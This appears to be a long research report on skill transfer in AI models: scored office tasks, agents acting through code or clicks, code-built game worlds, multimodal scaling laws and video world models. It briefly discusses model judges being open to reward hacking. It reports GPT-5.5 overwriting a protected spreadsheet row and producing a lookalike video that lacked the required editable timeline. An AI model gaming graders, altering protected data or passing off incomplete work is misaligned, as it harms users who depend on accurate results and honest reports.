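If practising code improves other skills only a little, a developer can have the model practise those skills directly. Scoring the attempts is easier than it looks for office work, because a finished task often leaves something a program can inspect. Ritchie and colleagues scored their tasks with ordinary programs that checked files, calendars and other results against several criteria. On 40 tasks kept out of training, the model's successes rose from 4 to 11.

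For open-ended work, a model can score the attempts against a rubric. Experts list criteria for a good answer, and the score is the share of criteria the answer meets. Mehta and colleagues report that in earlier work at Surge, training with such rubrics raised scores by 22 points on a test of whether a model keeps following instructions through a long conversation. But a rubric covers only the qualities that somebody managed to write down, so an essay can meet every criterion and still be boring.

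A model can also judge whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues used a small model to do this for science questions, where correct answers may be worded differently. Its judgements were unreliable, so they filtered the questions especially strictly and kept only 3,600 of 232,000. Some of those removed were duplicates or too easy, but good questions that can be scored reliably are still much scarcer than questions in general.

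Model judges also bring back reward hacking in another form. Unlike a program that compares numbers, a model that grades prose might give a wrong answer a high score because it sounds confident. Developers can reduce this risk with stronger judges, more specific rubrics and occasional human checks, but these make each attempt more expensive to score.

Even a reliable score doesn't guarantee progress. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics but got significantly worse on the knowledge-intensive tests. They also examined a released model trained on financial questions, whose score for checking claims against tables fell from 64% to 48%. Medicine and finance may have so little in common that training in one doesn't improve performance in the other. If so, a developer would need separate tasks for each profession, and perhaps for each part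 of it.

Practising several fields at once seems to work better than practising one and relying on the skills to carry over. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six of their fields together, and it generally did as well in each field as a model that had practised only that one, and sometimes better. Their final 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.2% over 17 tests, against 47.5% for the best comparable open model, which had practised mainly mathematics. The mathematics-focused model was still better at competition mathematics, scoring 47.5% to the broadly trained model's 34.9%, but it scored only 0.5% on the logic-grid puzzles, compared with 45.2%.

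## Can a model do other kinds of work by writing programs?

A model that writes good programs may not need much skill in another field if a program can do the work. A person who can't add up ten thousand numbers without a mistake can still write a formula that does. A model that can't edit video well may write a script for ffmpeg, a free program that cuts and joins video files using typed commands, and produce the clip that way. This isn't transfer, because the model hasn't become a better editor. Most of the transfer experiments wouldn't have detected this ability, since they mainly scored the model's own answers.

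Writing programs has limits as a way to do other kinds of work. A script can cut a film at exactly 12.4 seconds, but something must first work out that the speaker finishes her sentence there.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent a spreadsheet of 40,000 orders and asks which customers are spending less than last year. The agent reads the column names and a few rows, then writes a Python script that adds up each customer's orders by year. The script stops with an error because some amounts contain a pound sign. The agent adds a line that removes the sign and runs the script again.

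This time it prints 900 names, which seems like a lot. The agent prints the monthly totals, which show that this year's orders stop in August, so it compares only January through August of both years. The list shrinks to 210 names, and the agent saves them with a chart.

The model never adds up any amounts itself, but it has to know what a fair comparison is and notice when a result looks wrong. The pound sign caused an error message, but the missing months didn't, so a less careful agent would have handed over the 900 names.

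### Do people who can't program use coding agents?

Some models do other kinds of work by writing programs. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people with no programming background have used Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. After users pointed out that the tool was a general-purpose agent, Anthropic released Cowork, a version for people who don't program. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. He uses it to message colleagues who haven't updated a shared spreadsheet, and he had heard of a researcher who used it to search museum archives for basketry.

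These are anecdotes, many of them from the company selling the product. They don't show how many users can't program or how often the agent gets the job right. Users who can't program also can't easily check a script before it runs. Anthropic added protection against deletion after one user accidentally removed files.

### Code compared with text and clicks

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, gave 17 models the same tools and three ways to use them. A model could request one tool at a time in plain text or in JSON (a format with labelled fields), or it could write Python. In Python, a model can put a request inside a loop, so it can look up fifty flights in one step and keep the cheapest.

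Models were tested on 82 tasks, most of which required several tools, using Python, text or JSON. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for the highest, for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. When each task needed only one request, Python came first for just 8 models, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining steps. No open model solved more than 16% of the 82 tasks in any format. Apparently a model has to be fairly capable before writing code becomes a good way for it to act.

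Clicking is a stronger alternative, since developers design most desktop software for people who click. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 desktop tasks to complete either by clicking on what they saw or by using ready-made commands for each application. The best clicking agent completed 59.1% and the best command agent 48.2%, but the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks in the tests. When the researchers added the missing functions, success with commands rose to 69.3%. That figure is an upper bound, because they used the tests to find out what was missing. They also didn't let agents write programs that changed the files directly, so the experiment is better evidence about how well applications support commands than about code in general.

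*OpenComputer* (2026) compares agents that click with agents that can program freely on 343 tasks. The clicking agents passed more tasks, but working through code was much faster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds per task with code and 622 seconds with clicking.

Task length may matter too. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the model Kimi K2.6 in three ways: with code only, with clicks only, and with both. They used office tasks from OSWorld, an established test in which agents operate a real desktop, and 100 longer tasks that take people 2.3 hours on average. Scores are out of 100.

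| Allowed actions | OSWorld office tasks | Longer office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 55.62 | 14.41 |
| Clicks only | 68.90 | 0.78 |
| Both | 77.58 | 13.77 |

An agent that only clicks makes small errors that add up over a long task, which probably explains much of its sharp drop in score. The two sets of tasks are also scored differently, and any file from the longer tasks that fails a basic usability check gets zero. The gap between 14.41 and 13.77 is too small to mean much. The best human attempts averaged only 27.79 on the longer tasks.

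### Finishing a task and nearly finishing it

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a harder successor to OSWorld, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent claims travel expenses using receipts, bank records and emails, some of which arrive while it is working. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. If the checkpoints counted equally, an agent that passed 26 of 27 would get a partial score of 96% but no credit for completing the task.

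Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests, completing 20.6% of tasks with an average partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, 48.9%, but completed 18.2%.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also worked differently. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to software, whereas Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on those and 37% on clicks. GPT-5.5 scored zero on fewer tasks (19% against 31%). These are different models with one analysed run each, so the results don't establish that code does most of a task and clicks help finish it. When Opus 4.7 could take only one action at a time, it completed 13.9% of tasks, hardly more than GPT-5.5.

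*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let an agent switch between clicking and typing commands, and the share of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed rose from 2.8% to 8.3%. It also added a manager to track progress and an auditor to check the work, so the commands may not have caused the improvement. Later OSWorld 2.0 scores aren't always comparable with the original ones. For example, *RSIAgent* (2026) covers only the 82 tasks that work offline.

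### Building a world or drawing it

A model can make a street for a player to explore by writing a program for a game engine. The program specifies the buildings, where they stand and what happens when somebody opens a door. A video model can instead generate each new frame from the earlier frames and the player's movements.

Yoko Li (2026), in *The Next Frontier of Visual AI Is Code*, favours code for work that people will keep changing. She points out that a picture of a chair isn't enough for a game, which needs the chair's shape, its parts and how they move. An agent that builds the chair in code can also look at the result, find a crooked leg and correct only that leg. She still expects pixel models to be better at realism and texture. Li writes for an investment firm that is looking for start-ups in this field.

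| | Program for a game engine | Generated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Editability | One can change a single object or rule | One has to retouch the picture or generate it again |
| Consistency | The engine keeps track of objects out of view | A place may look different on a second visit |
| Realism | Good for objects, but people often move stiffly | Natural texture, light and movement |
| Cost | Mostly up front, when the model writes the program | Rises with every second of video |

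An Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 a single prompt for a shooting game and, after eight hours and about $550, had a browser-based level set in a rainy port, according to TMTPost's *从Vibe Video到Vibe World，Claude、GPT与视频模型争当“造物主”？*. If a thousand people play it, the game will have cost 55 cents a player to write, whereas a video model would have to generate new frames for each player. Another user had GPT-6 Astra rebuild a steam train from an old picture as 3,295 separately editable objects. But people share their successes, so examples like these are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. Axios was similarly cautious about OpenAI's claim that Astra can build a 3D city in the game engine Unity.

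*From Pixels to States* (2026) notes that interaction in generated worlds has mostly meant looking and moving around. That is changing. TMTPost describes a system from the company PixVerse that lets players add objects by typing instructions while the video runs. Editing remains difficult even when a model generates a 3D scene rather than just video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) explains that nearly all such scenes don't store objects separately, so a designer can't simply select a lamp and move it.

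Developers increasingly combine programs with video models. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent builds a rough 3D draft and a video model supplies the final appearance. In *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), a game engine tracks the player's health, possessions and collisions while a video model draws the scene.

*Coda-DaVinci* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this combination against video generation alone. Experts rated videos for 94 tasks on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing how each video was made. Twenty-nine of the tasks involved a lot of movement by people and objects. The table compares direct generation with the best of ten ways of making a code draft first.

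| Average rating | All tasks: direct | All tasks: code draft | Movement tasks: direct | Movement tasks: code draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.48 | 2.97 |
| Following instructions | 1.82 | 2.97 | 1.83 | 2.93 |
| Physical plausibility | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 2.03 |
| Naturalness and realism | 2.17 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 1.45 |

Code made the videos follow the prompt much more closely, but it made movement look less natural. More detailed drafts often made the movement worse because the video model copied their stiff limbs. Ji and colleagues therefore designed their final system to model objects such as a knife and leave the hands to the video model. Choosing the best of ten methods after seeing the ratings also slightly overstates the benefit of code.

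A code draft sets where things are, but not everything about how they look. *Eidetic Code World Model* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having the camera leave a place for 15 to 60 seconds and then return. With Code World Model, only 10.9% of the details stayed the same, and the flowerpots in one scene changed. Adding a 3D memory of what the video model had already drawn raised that share to 52.1%. An ordinary game engine wouldn't have this problem, since it draws the same stored flowerpots each time.

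Diagrams and lettering also look better when made with code. *Code2Video* (2025) reports that teaching videos made with code had clear text and formulas, while Google's Veo 3 often produced blurry or garbled text. Videos made by people were still strong competition.

### Where a program isn't enough

A program can sort and delete wedding photos, but it has to call a vision model to find the ones in which somebody's eyes are closed. A program that makes subtitles for an interview relies on a speech model. In both cases the code only handles the files, and the ability to interpret them comes from training on images or sound. The combined video systems likewise depend on a model trained on video.

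Every agent in the original OSWorld 2.0 tests worked from screenshots, so computer use is weak evidence that a developer can do without images. A software-first developer could use vision and speech models from other companies, but some company would still have to train those models.

Agents struggle with timing even when they can see what to do. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a booking page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Code could solve some timing problems, because a script that finds the button by name can press it within milliseconds. Of the tasks that people finish within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard.

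But bypassing the visible interface is risky. In another task, GPT-5.5 directly edited the hidden contents of a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases below it.

In video editing, a script that looks adequate can miss what the task requires. When OSWorld 2.0 asked agents to reproduce an edit, they studied still frames and ran simple ffmpeg commands, but lost the timing of the transitions. GPT-5.5 tried to make a video that looked similar, without the editable timeline the task required. An agent that got all this right would still need to judge whether a pause is funny or merely long, and it would get no error message if it judged wrong.

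Skills that depend on touch are harder still to handle by writing programs, and OSWorld and similar tests don't measure them because they take place entirely on a computer. A program can make a robot's gripper close with a force of five newtons, but few bakers could say how much force to use on dough. A robot might learn the right force from touch sensors over many batches, but then it would be learning the skill itself, which writing a program was supposed to make unnecessary.

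## Does adding images, audio and video make a model better in general?

A program needs a vision model to sort photos because visual tasks require visual data. Supporters of the multimodal-first strategy make a larger claim, that training a model on images, audio and video also improves its reasoning about text. Researchers can test this by training models with and without the extra data and comparing them on text. So far, adding images and video has changed the text results very little, and usually for the worse.

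### Two ways to build a multimodal model

Late fusion, the method that needs less compute, starts with a finished language model. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a typical version. An encoder already trained on images turns each picture into 576 lists of numbers. A small connecting network learns from a million captioned images to convert those lists into a form the language model can process like tokens, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The language model then trains on 3.5 million instructions with answers, about 2 million of which come with a picture.

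In early fusion, the model trains on text and images together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), a study largely by Apple researchers, compared early and late fusion across 457 models. It found that late fusion had no inherent advantage, and that early fusion was more efficient to train and performed better in smaller models.

Adding images late in training may also make a model use them less. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, reports that models given images late adjust their visual parts less and rely on what they learned from text. Such a model might answer that a banana is yellow even when the one in the picture is green.

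Both approaches have to turn pictures and sound into tokens. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, far too many to predict one by one. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, compressed each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and replaced each cell with the closest of 8,192 learned patterns. That gives 1,024 tokens, which a model can predict as it predicts words. They turned speech into 50 tokens a second, each chosen from 2,000 learned sounds.

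*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this rounding. Its model receives a picture as 256 lists of numbers and learns to recover them from a noisy copy, while learning text by next-token prediction.

The same number of tokens can hold very different amounts of content. At 40 tokens a second, a fairly common rate, an hour of speech takes 144,000 tokens, while its transcript would take about 12,000. An hour of video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame takes over 900,000.

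### A formula for learning from mixed data

For a model trained on one kind of data, researchers usually predict the loss, which is the average penalty on data the model hasn't seen, with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how much a larger model lowers the loss, and $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for more data.

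Aghajanyan and colleagues extended this to pairs of data types. They trained over 250 models on seven types, including text, code, images and speech. For types $i$ and $j$ in equal amounts, their formula is

$$L(N,D_i,D_j) = \frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i|+|D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

The fraction at the start is the average loss of two separate models, one for each type. $C_{ij}$ is the most that training on both types together can reduce the loss, for example because speech and text contain the same words. The last two terms are the loss added because the two types compete for a limited model and limited training. $|D_i|$ and $|D_j|$ are the numbers of tokens of each type, and the other symbols have the same roles as before. If $C_{ij}$ is larger than the last two terms combined, one mixed model has a lower loss than the average of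 two separate ones, which is called synergy.

The penalties shrink as the model and its data grow, so any pair of modalities with a positive $C_{ij}$ should eventually reach synergy. Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that speech and text would do so at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on roughly that much data, and it showed the predicted synergy.

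The prediction was impressive, but the formula averages the two losses. A model that improved a lot at speech and got slightly worse at text would still count as showing synergy. We need a separate text loss to know whether adding speech made the model better at text.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, provide one. They fitted a formula to 268 training runs on text, images and audio, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. For data type $m$, the loss is

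$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left[N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left[U_m\,\phi_m(r_m)\,e^{\sum_{k\neq m} v_{k\to m}h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

$E_m$, $A_m$, $B_m$ and the two exponents mean the same as before, but for type $m$. $h_m$ is the share of training tokens of type $m$, and $h_k$ is the share of another type $k$. If $c_m$ is negative, other data uses up some of the model's capacity for type $m$. $U_m$ is the number of distinct tokens of type $m$, $r_m$ is how many times the model goes through them, and $\phi_m(r_m)$ is the number of passes over fresh data that would help as much. For images, endless repetition helps only about as much as two passes over fresh data.

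The interaction term is $v_{k\to m}$. It is positive if training on type $k$ makes each token of type $m$ more useful, and negative if it makes them less useful. The fitted values were:

| Data added | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.583 | −0.102 |
| Images | −0.558 | – | −0.795 |
| Audio | +0.146 | +0.130 | – |

When Khandelwal and colleagues left out one model size at a time, the two positive values for audio varied so much that the true values could easily be zero.

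Suppose a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens. Images then make up one eleventh of the data, and $e^{-0.558/11}$ is about 0.95, so the text is worth about 950 billion tokens. With $c_{\text{text}} = -0.46$, the model also loses about 4% of its effective parameters for text. These losses are modest given that the model gains the ability to process images. If the developer adds as many image tokens as text tokens, the text is worth about 24% less and the effective parameters for text fall by about 21%.

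Those examples add images to the text, as in the additive design that Petty and colleagues used for code. With a fixed computing budget, giving half the tokens to images means giving up half the text. The remaining text is then equivalent to only 38% of what a text-only model would get, mostly because there is less of it. By this formula, a developer who cares only about text, and has enough of it, should train only on text.

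The formula also weakens the argument that video can replace text once the web's supply of text runs out. More pictures would improve the model's handling of pictures, but they wouldn't make up for the missing text.

We shouldn't extend either formula to the largest models with much confidence, because each one's assumptions partly determine its answer. Aghajanyan and colleagues assume that mixing two types of data can lower the loss by a fixed amount, so growth eventually turns competition into synergy. Khandelwal and colleagues assume that the final loss $E_m$ is the same for every mixture, so with negative coefficients, the harm to text shrinks as models grow but never becomes a benefit. Their formula predicted eight of nine losses in new training runs to within 2.6%, but the largest of those models had 12.6 billion parameters. An error of 2.6% is also larger than the effect on text of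 adding a few images.

### What happens to text when a model trains on images and video?

Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained models on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data, and compared them with a model trained only on the text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. The model with added video did slightly better than the text-only model on web pages like those in its training data, and slightly worse on a less similar collection of notes. The model with captioned images did worst.

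The model given half a trillion tokens of video received twice as much training as the one without it, but the two were about level on language. A clear improvement would have made the case against text-only models look stronger, a case argued by LeCun, one of the paper's senior authors.

Tong and colleagues' results at equal computing budgets are mixed. An ordinary model had a perplexity (lower is better) of 13.3 with visual data and 13.6 with text alone. A mixture-of-experts model, where each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks, scored 12.3 with visual data and 12.0 without. Tong and colleagues don't say whether the budget covered the visual tokens as well as the text. If it did, the ordinary model's result is remarkable, because it matched a text-only model after reading less text. If it didn't, the visual data was extra training.

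*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes results on 11 tests of reading, common sense and factual knowledge. The models trained on 50 billion tokens of text and up to 200 billion tokens of visual data. When the visual task was to describe images, the text scores fell slightly. When the task was to generate images, the scores rose and fell with no clear trend. With the most visual data, the model had five times as much training as the text-only one but showed no clear gain on these tests. Spending the same budget on more text would very probably have produced better scores.

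Tong and colleagues blame the decline on captions, which are written differently from most web text. Captions could also explain some of the interference that Khandelwal and colleagues found, since their images had them too. But *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes another experiment in which most of the images had no captions. Each model was trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of one kind of visual data.

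| Visual data | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Squares of a single colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Photographs made the model slightly worse at text even though few had captions, so captions can't be the whole problem. The benefit from coloured squares is harder for the multimodal-first camp to explain. If pictures helped with language by teaching a model about the world, photographs should help more than blank squares. The benefit must come from something else, perhaps a side effect on how the model trains, and it disappeared when the pictures had anything in them.

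None of these studies reports a separate result for writing code. Khandelwal and colleagues included code in their text, but they give a single loss for all of it. So these studies provide no direct evidence on whether visual training helps or harms programming.

Training a model on both text and images also doesn't make the two interchangeable. *TokenSwap* (2026) compares how accurately models answer when a passage is all text and when images replace part of it. With images, accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 percentage points for models trained to reason step by step, and often by more than 15 for other models. Models trained with more computing power had only slightly smaller drops.

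Training on both text and visual data may become more demanding as models grow. In ordinary models, Tong and colleagues found that the optimal amount of visual data rises faster with model size than the optimal amount of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 14 times as much visual data, relative to text, as one with 1 billion. The gap was smaller in mixture-of-experts models, and Khandelwal and colleagues, who used only that design, found no such gap, so the problem may come more from the architecture than from vision.

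### Do speech models reason worse than text models?

Models are generally less accurate when a question is spoken than when it is written. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports on four speech models that received two sets of matching questions as speech and as text. All four were less accurate with speech on both sets.

Training can close part of this gap. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method designed to bring a model's spoken performance up to its written performance.

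| Model | Text, before | Text, after | Speech, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.17% | 78.56% | 76.84% |
| Phi-4-MM | 78.39% | 83.82% | 79.80% |

After training, both models answered spoken questions better than they had answered written ones before. The paper suggests that knowledge learned from speech strengthened the models' reasoning in text. That may be so, but the models had also practised reasoning, which could improve the text scores without sound. Repeating the training with only written questions would be a good check.

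Easy questions make the gap look smaller than it is. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model with an average gap of 0.7%, trained with under 300 hours of audio. But most of the tests in that average required little reasoning, and every speech model the researchers tried had a larger gap on harder tests.

One explanation is that the models lose track of names. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the gap is concentrated in logic problems about particular people or things. The speech encoder merges neighbouring moments of sound, which blurs the boundaries between words, so the model may confuse who did what. The paper proposes having the model write down the names before it reasons, which in effect turns the important part of the speech back into text.

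Voice assistants also can't pause for long. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) points out that a text model can try several approaches before answering, while a voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said. The benchmark compares voice systems with separate text models built for accuracy, so it measures what a user loses by talking to an assistant. Part of that loss comes from the need to answer quickly rather than from the use of audio.

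A model can reason badly about speech without having become worse at text. Khandelwal and colleagues found almost no interference from audio with text, although in their formula audio still uses up some of the model's capacity. If a tenth of the tokens are audio and the rest are text, the model loses about 4% of its effective parameters for text. This loss is small, but there is no sign of a benefit to text that would justify it.

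Adding other kinds of data late in training can do much more damage. Khandelwal and colleagues took a finished text-only model and continued training it on a mixture that was only 20% text, with the rest split between images and audio. Its text loss rose sharply and didn't settle. This didn't happen with 80% text. A developer who adds images and audio to a good language model therefore has to keep enough text in the training mixture.

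### What do text and code teach a model about pictures?

The evidence for transfer from text to vision is much better. Han and colleagues trained 16 language models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law or writing about food. They then gave every model the same encoder and visual training. The best models on tests that involve counting objects and judging their positions had learned from code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about the arts or food.

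A small amount of text about how things look helped a lot, but adding more soon stopped helping. Reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, kept helping as its share grew. Han and colleagues conclude that models gain a general reasoning ability from such text and can apply it to pictures after fairly little visual training.

A software-first developer can therefore spend most of the budget on text and code and add vision later. But mathematics and academic writing also helped, so the benefit isn't unique to code. Other structured text helped in a similar way in the experiments on pretraining with code.

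Perception, meaning what the model can make out in a picture, depended more on the encoder and the visual examples. The encoder had already learned from images, and the models were then trained on about 3 million more. Training on more Python code can't teach a model to distinguish a crack in a pipe from a hair on the lens in a photograph.

Some apparent skill at visual reasoning may also be good guessing. Han and colleagues show that models can learn to answer some visual questions without seeing the picture, relying on the wording and on what is usually true. A model trained on code may simply be better at this kind of guessing.

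Tong and colleagues have stronger evidence that varied training data improves a model's vision. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. They trained others on 20 billion tokens of such questions and used text, captioned images or video for the remaining 80 billion. All of the mixed models did better than the first. Even plain video helped, though it contained no questions or answers, so training on sensory data does transfer to other tasks, at least when those tasks are also visual.

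Text seems to help more with understanding images than with generating them. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two tasks separately, text had an effect of +0.400 on understanding and −0.716 on generation, which explains the overall −0.583. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that text improved both, but its models generate images by removing noise and use separate subnetworks for text and images. The disagreement may come from these design differences.

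### If a model can draw something, does it understand it?

Hassabis argued that a model which can generate a realistic world must in some sense have understood it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests a simple version of this claim with computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and other shapes. The researchers removed one concept, such as "large" or "behind and to the right", from the captions and questions, but left it in the examples used to train the model to draw. They also trained a model on data that lacked the concept entirely.

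Learning to draw sizes and positions gave the models almost no ability to answer questions about them. Counting improved slightly, but learning to draw colours and shapes didn't help at all with questions about them. The researchers then trained the models on questions about the missing colours and shapes. Models that had already drawn them learned much faster, and their average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher.

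So drawing had taught the model something, but the model couldn't use it to answer questions until it had been trained to answer them. However, models that had learned about sizes, positions and numbers from questions could draw them somewhat better than models with no training on them. The models were small and the scenes very simple, but the results give little reason to assume that a convincing video generator can also explain what is happening in its videos.

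### Small models, few frames and narrow tests

Most of these models have a few billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. A small model has less room to learn about images without getting worse at text. If a benefit to reasoning appears only in very large models, as Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula allows, most of these experiments would have missed it.

These experiments also mainly used still images. Khandelwal and colleagues used no video, and Tong and colleagues used video at one frame a second. A cup that slides off a kitchen table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it can fall and break between two frames. The training data would then show the cup on the table and the pieces on the floor but not the fall, which would teach a model little about gravity.

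Tong and colleagues also left out documents in which pictures and text explain each other, such as repair manuals. A model may learn the most about language from pictures in documents like these. Studies that do use matched pictures and text have trouble isolating the value of the matching. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that several of them reduced the share of matched data by adding more text, which also changed the total amount of data.

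The tests are also a problem. Perplexity on web pages mostly reflects how well a model has learned the way people write, and someone who spent a year watching rivers might get no better at predicting the next word of a web page. The 11 text tests include PIQA's practical questions, but none requires a long plan. To find out whether video improves planning, as advocates of world models expect, researchers would need to train two large models with the same amount of compute, one of them partly on video with many frames a second, and then have both plan a task such as moving a factory from a written description.

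## Do models trained on video learn how the physical world works?

Training on video has so far done little to improve how models handle text, but it should be much better suited to teaching them physics. A clip of a falling cup shows how it falls, while a sentence about it usually mentions only the result. Developers who train models on video expect them to learn how objects behave by predicting such clips, and then to use that knowledge to act.

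### Generating the next frames

Sora, Veo and DeepMind's Genie, which generates worlds that a player can explore, all predict the future as pictures. Models of this kind usually learn by removing noise. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe a common version. The training program mixes a real clip $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

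At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the clean clip. A network $f$ receives the mixture and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the clip. To make a new video, the system starts with pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in steps of size $d$:

$$x_{\tau+d} = x_\tau + f(x_\tau,\tau)\,d$$

If a pixel's noise value is −0.2 and its clean value is 0.8, the direction is +1, and four steps of 0.25 bring the pixel to its clean value. The network does this for the whole picture at once, guided by a written prompt or by earlier frames. Genie also uses the player's inputs.

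This avoids the problem LeCun raised, that a model which predicts pixels produces a blurry average. If a ball might roll to −1 or +1, the best first guess from pure noise is still 0, the average. But each step makes the picture a little more definite and pushes the next step towards one side, so the finished video shows the ball in one place. This takes extra computation, since typical models of this kind use 64 or more steps.

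The design discards very little that a viewer could see. Most systems compress the video before they work on it, but they have to keep enough to rebuild the picture. Keeping this detail helps if nobody knows in advance what will matter. A cable on the floor is irrelevant to most predictions about a room, but it matters if a robot is about to walk across the room. Developers can also watch the output for errors. However, the model has to use much of its capacity on details such as carpet texture.

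### Predicting a representation

Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts the output of its own encoder instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each training clip into small patches and hide some of them. The encoder processes the visible patches, and a predictor estimates what the encoder would have produced for the hidden ones. Training minimizes

$$\lVert P(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

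Here $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $\Delta$ marks where they were, and $y$ is the video the model must fill in. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. $\bar\theta$ is a slowly changing average of the encoder's past parameters, and "sg" means that training doesn't adjust the target directly. These two features guard against the encoder giving every scene the same numbers.

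The model turns the 196,608 numbers in a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into 360,448, so its representation is larger than the picture. The encoder can still drop unpredictable detail, because nothing in training rewards keeping it. Assran and colleagues think this leaves more of the model's capacity for things like the path of a moving object.

One test of V-JEPA 2 was to predict what a person in a kitchen would do a second later. The model had the right action among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier model, which was eight times as large. In one mistake, it predicted that the person would put down a package of spices, but the package contained tea. That may be an ordinary recognition error, but the contents of a package are also the kind of detail that an encoder could drop without much penalty.

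### Solving puzzles by making a video

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether a video generator can solve problems it wasn't trained for. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video starting from the picture. To solve a maze, for example, the video had to show a red circle sliding along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. The researchers call this frame-by-frame problem solving "chain-of-frames", by analogy with the steps a language model writes out.

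The researchers generated 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks, they made 12 attempts each and judged the results themselves, counting any success as a sign that the model has the ability. They measured seven other tasks more systematically. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten tries, up from 14% for Veo 2, which was released months earlier. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 showed the right number up to 93% of the time within ten tries.

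Ten tries is a generous allowance, because a model with only a 14% chance of solving each maze on a single try would also solve about 78% of them within ten. This matters little for mazes, since a program can check the paths and pick out a correct video, but it would matter for a task with no such check.

Veo 3 also did badly on some simple problems. When it was shown how one shape had been rotated or reflected and had to do the same to another, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, so it was making a consistent mistake. In a test of symmetry, the wording of the prompt changed the success rate by as much as 64 percentage points. The model also separated objects from their surroundings better when asked for a green background than for a white one, possibly because it had seen many green screens.

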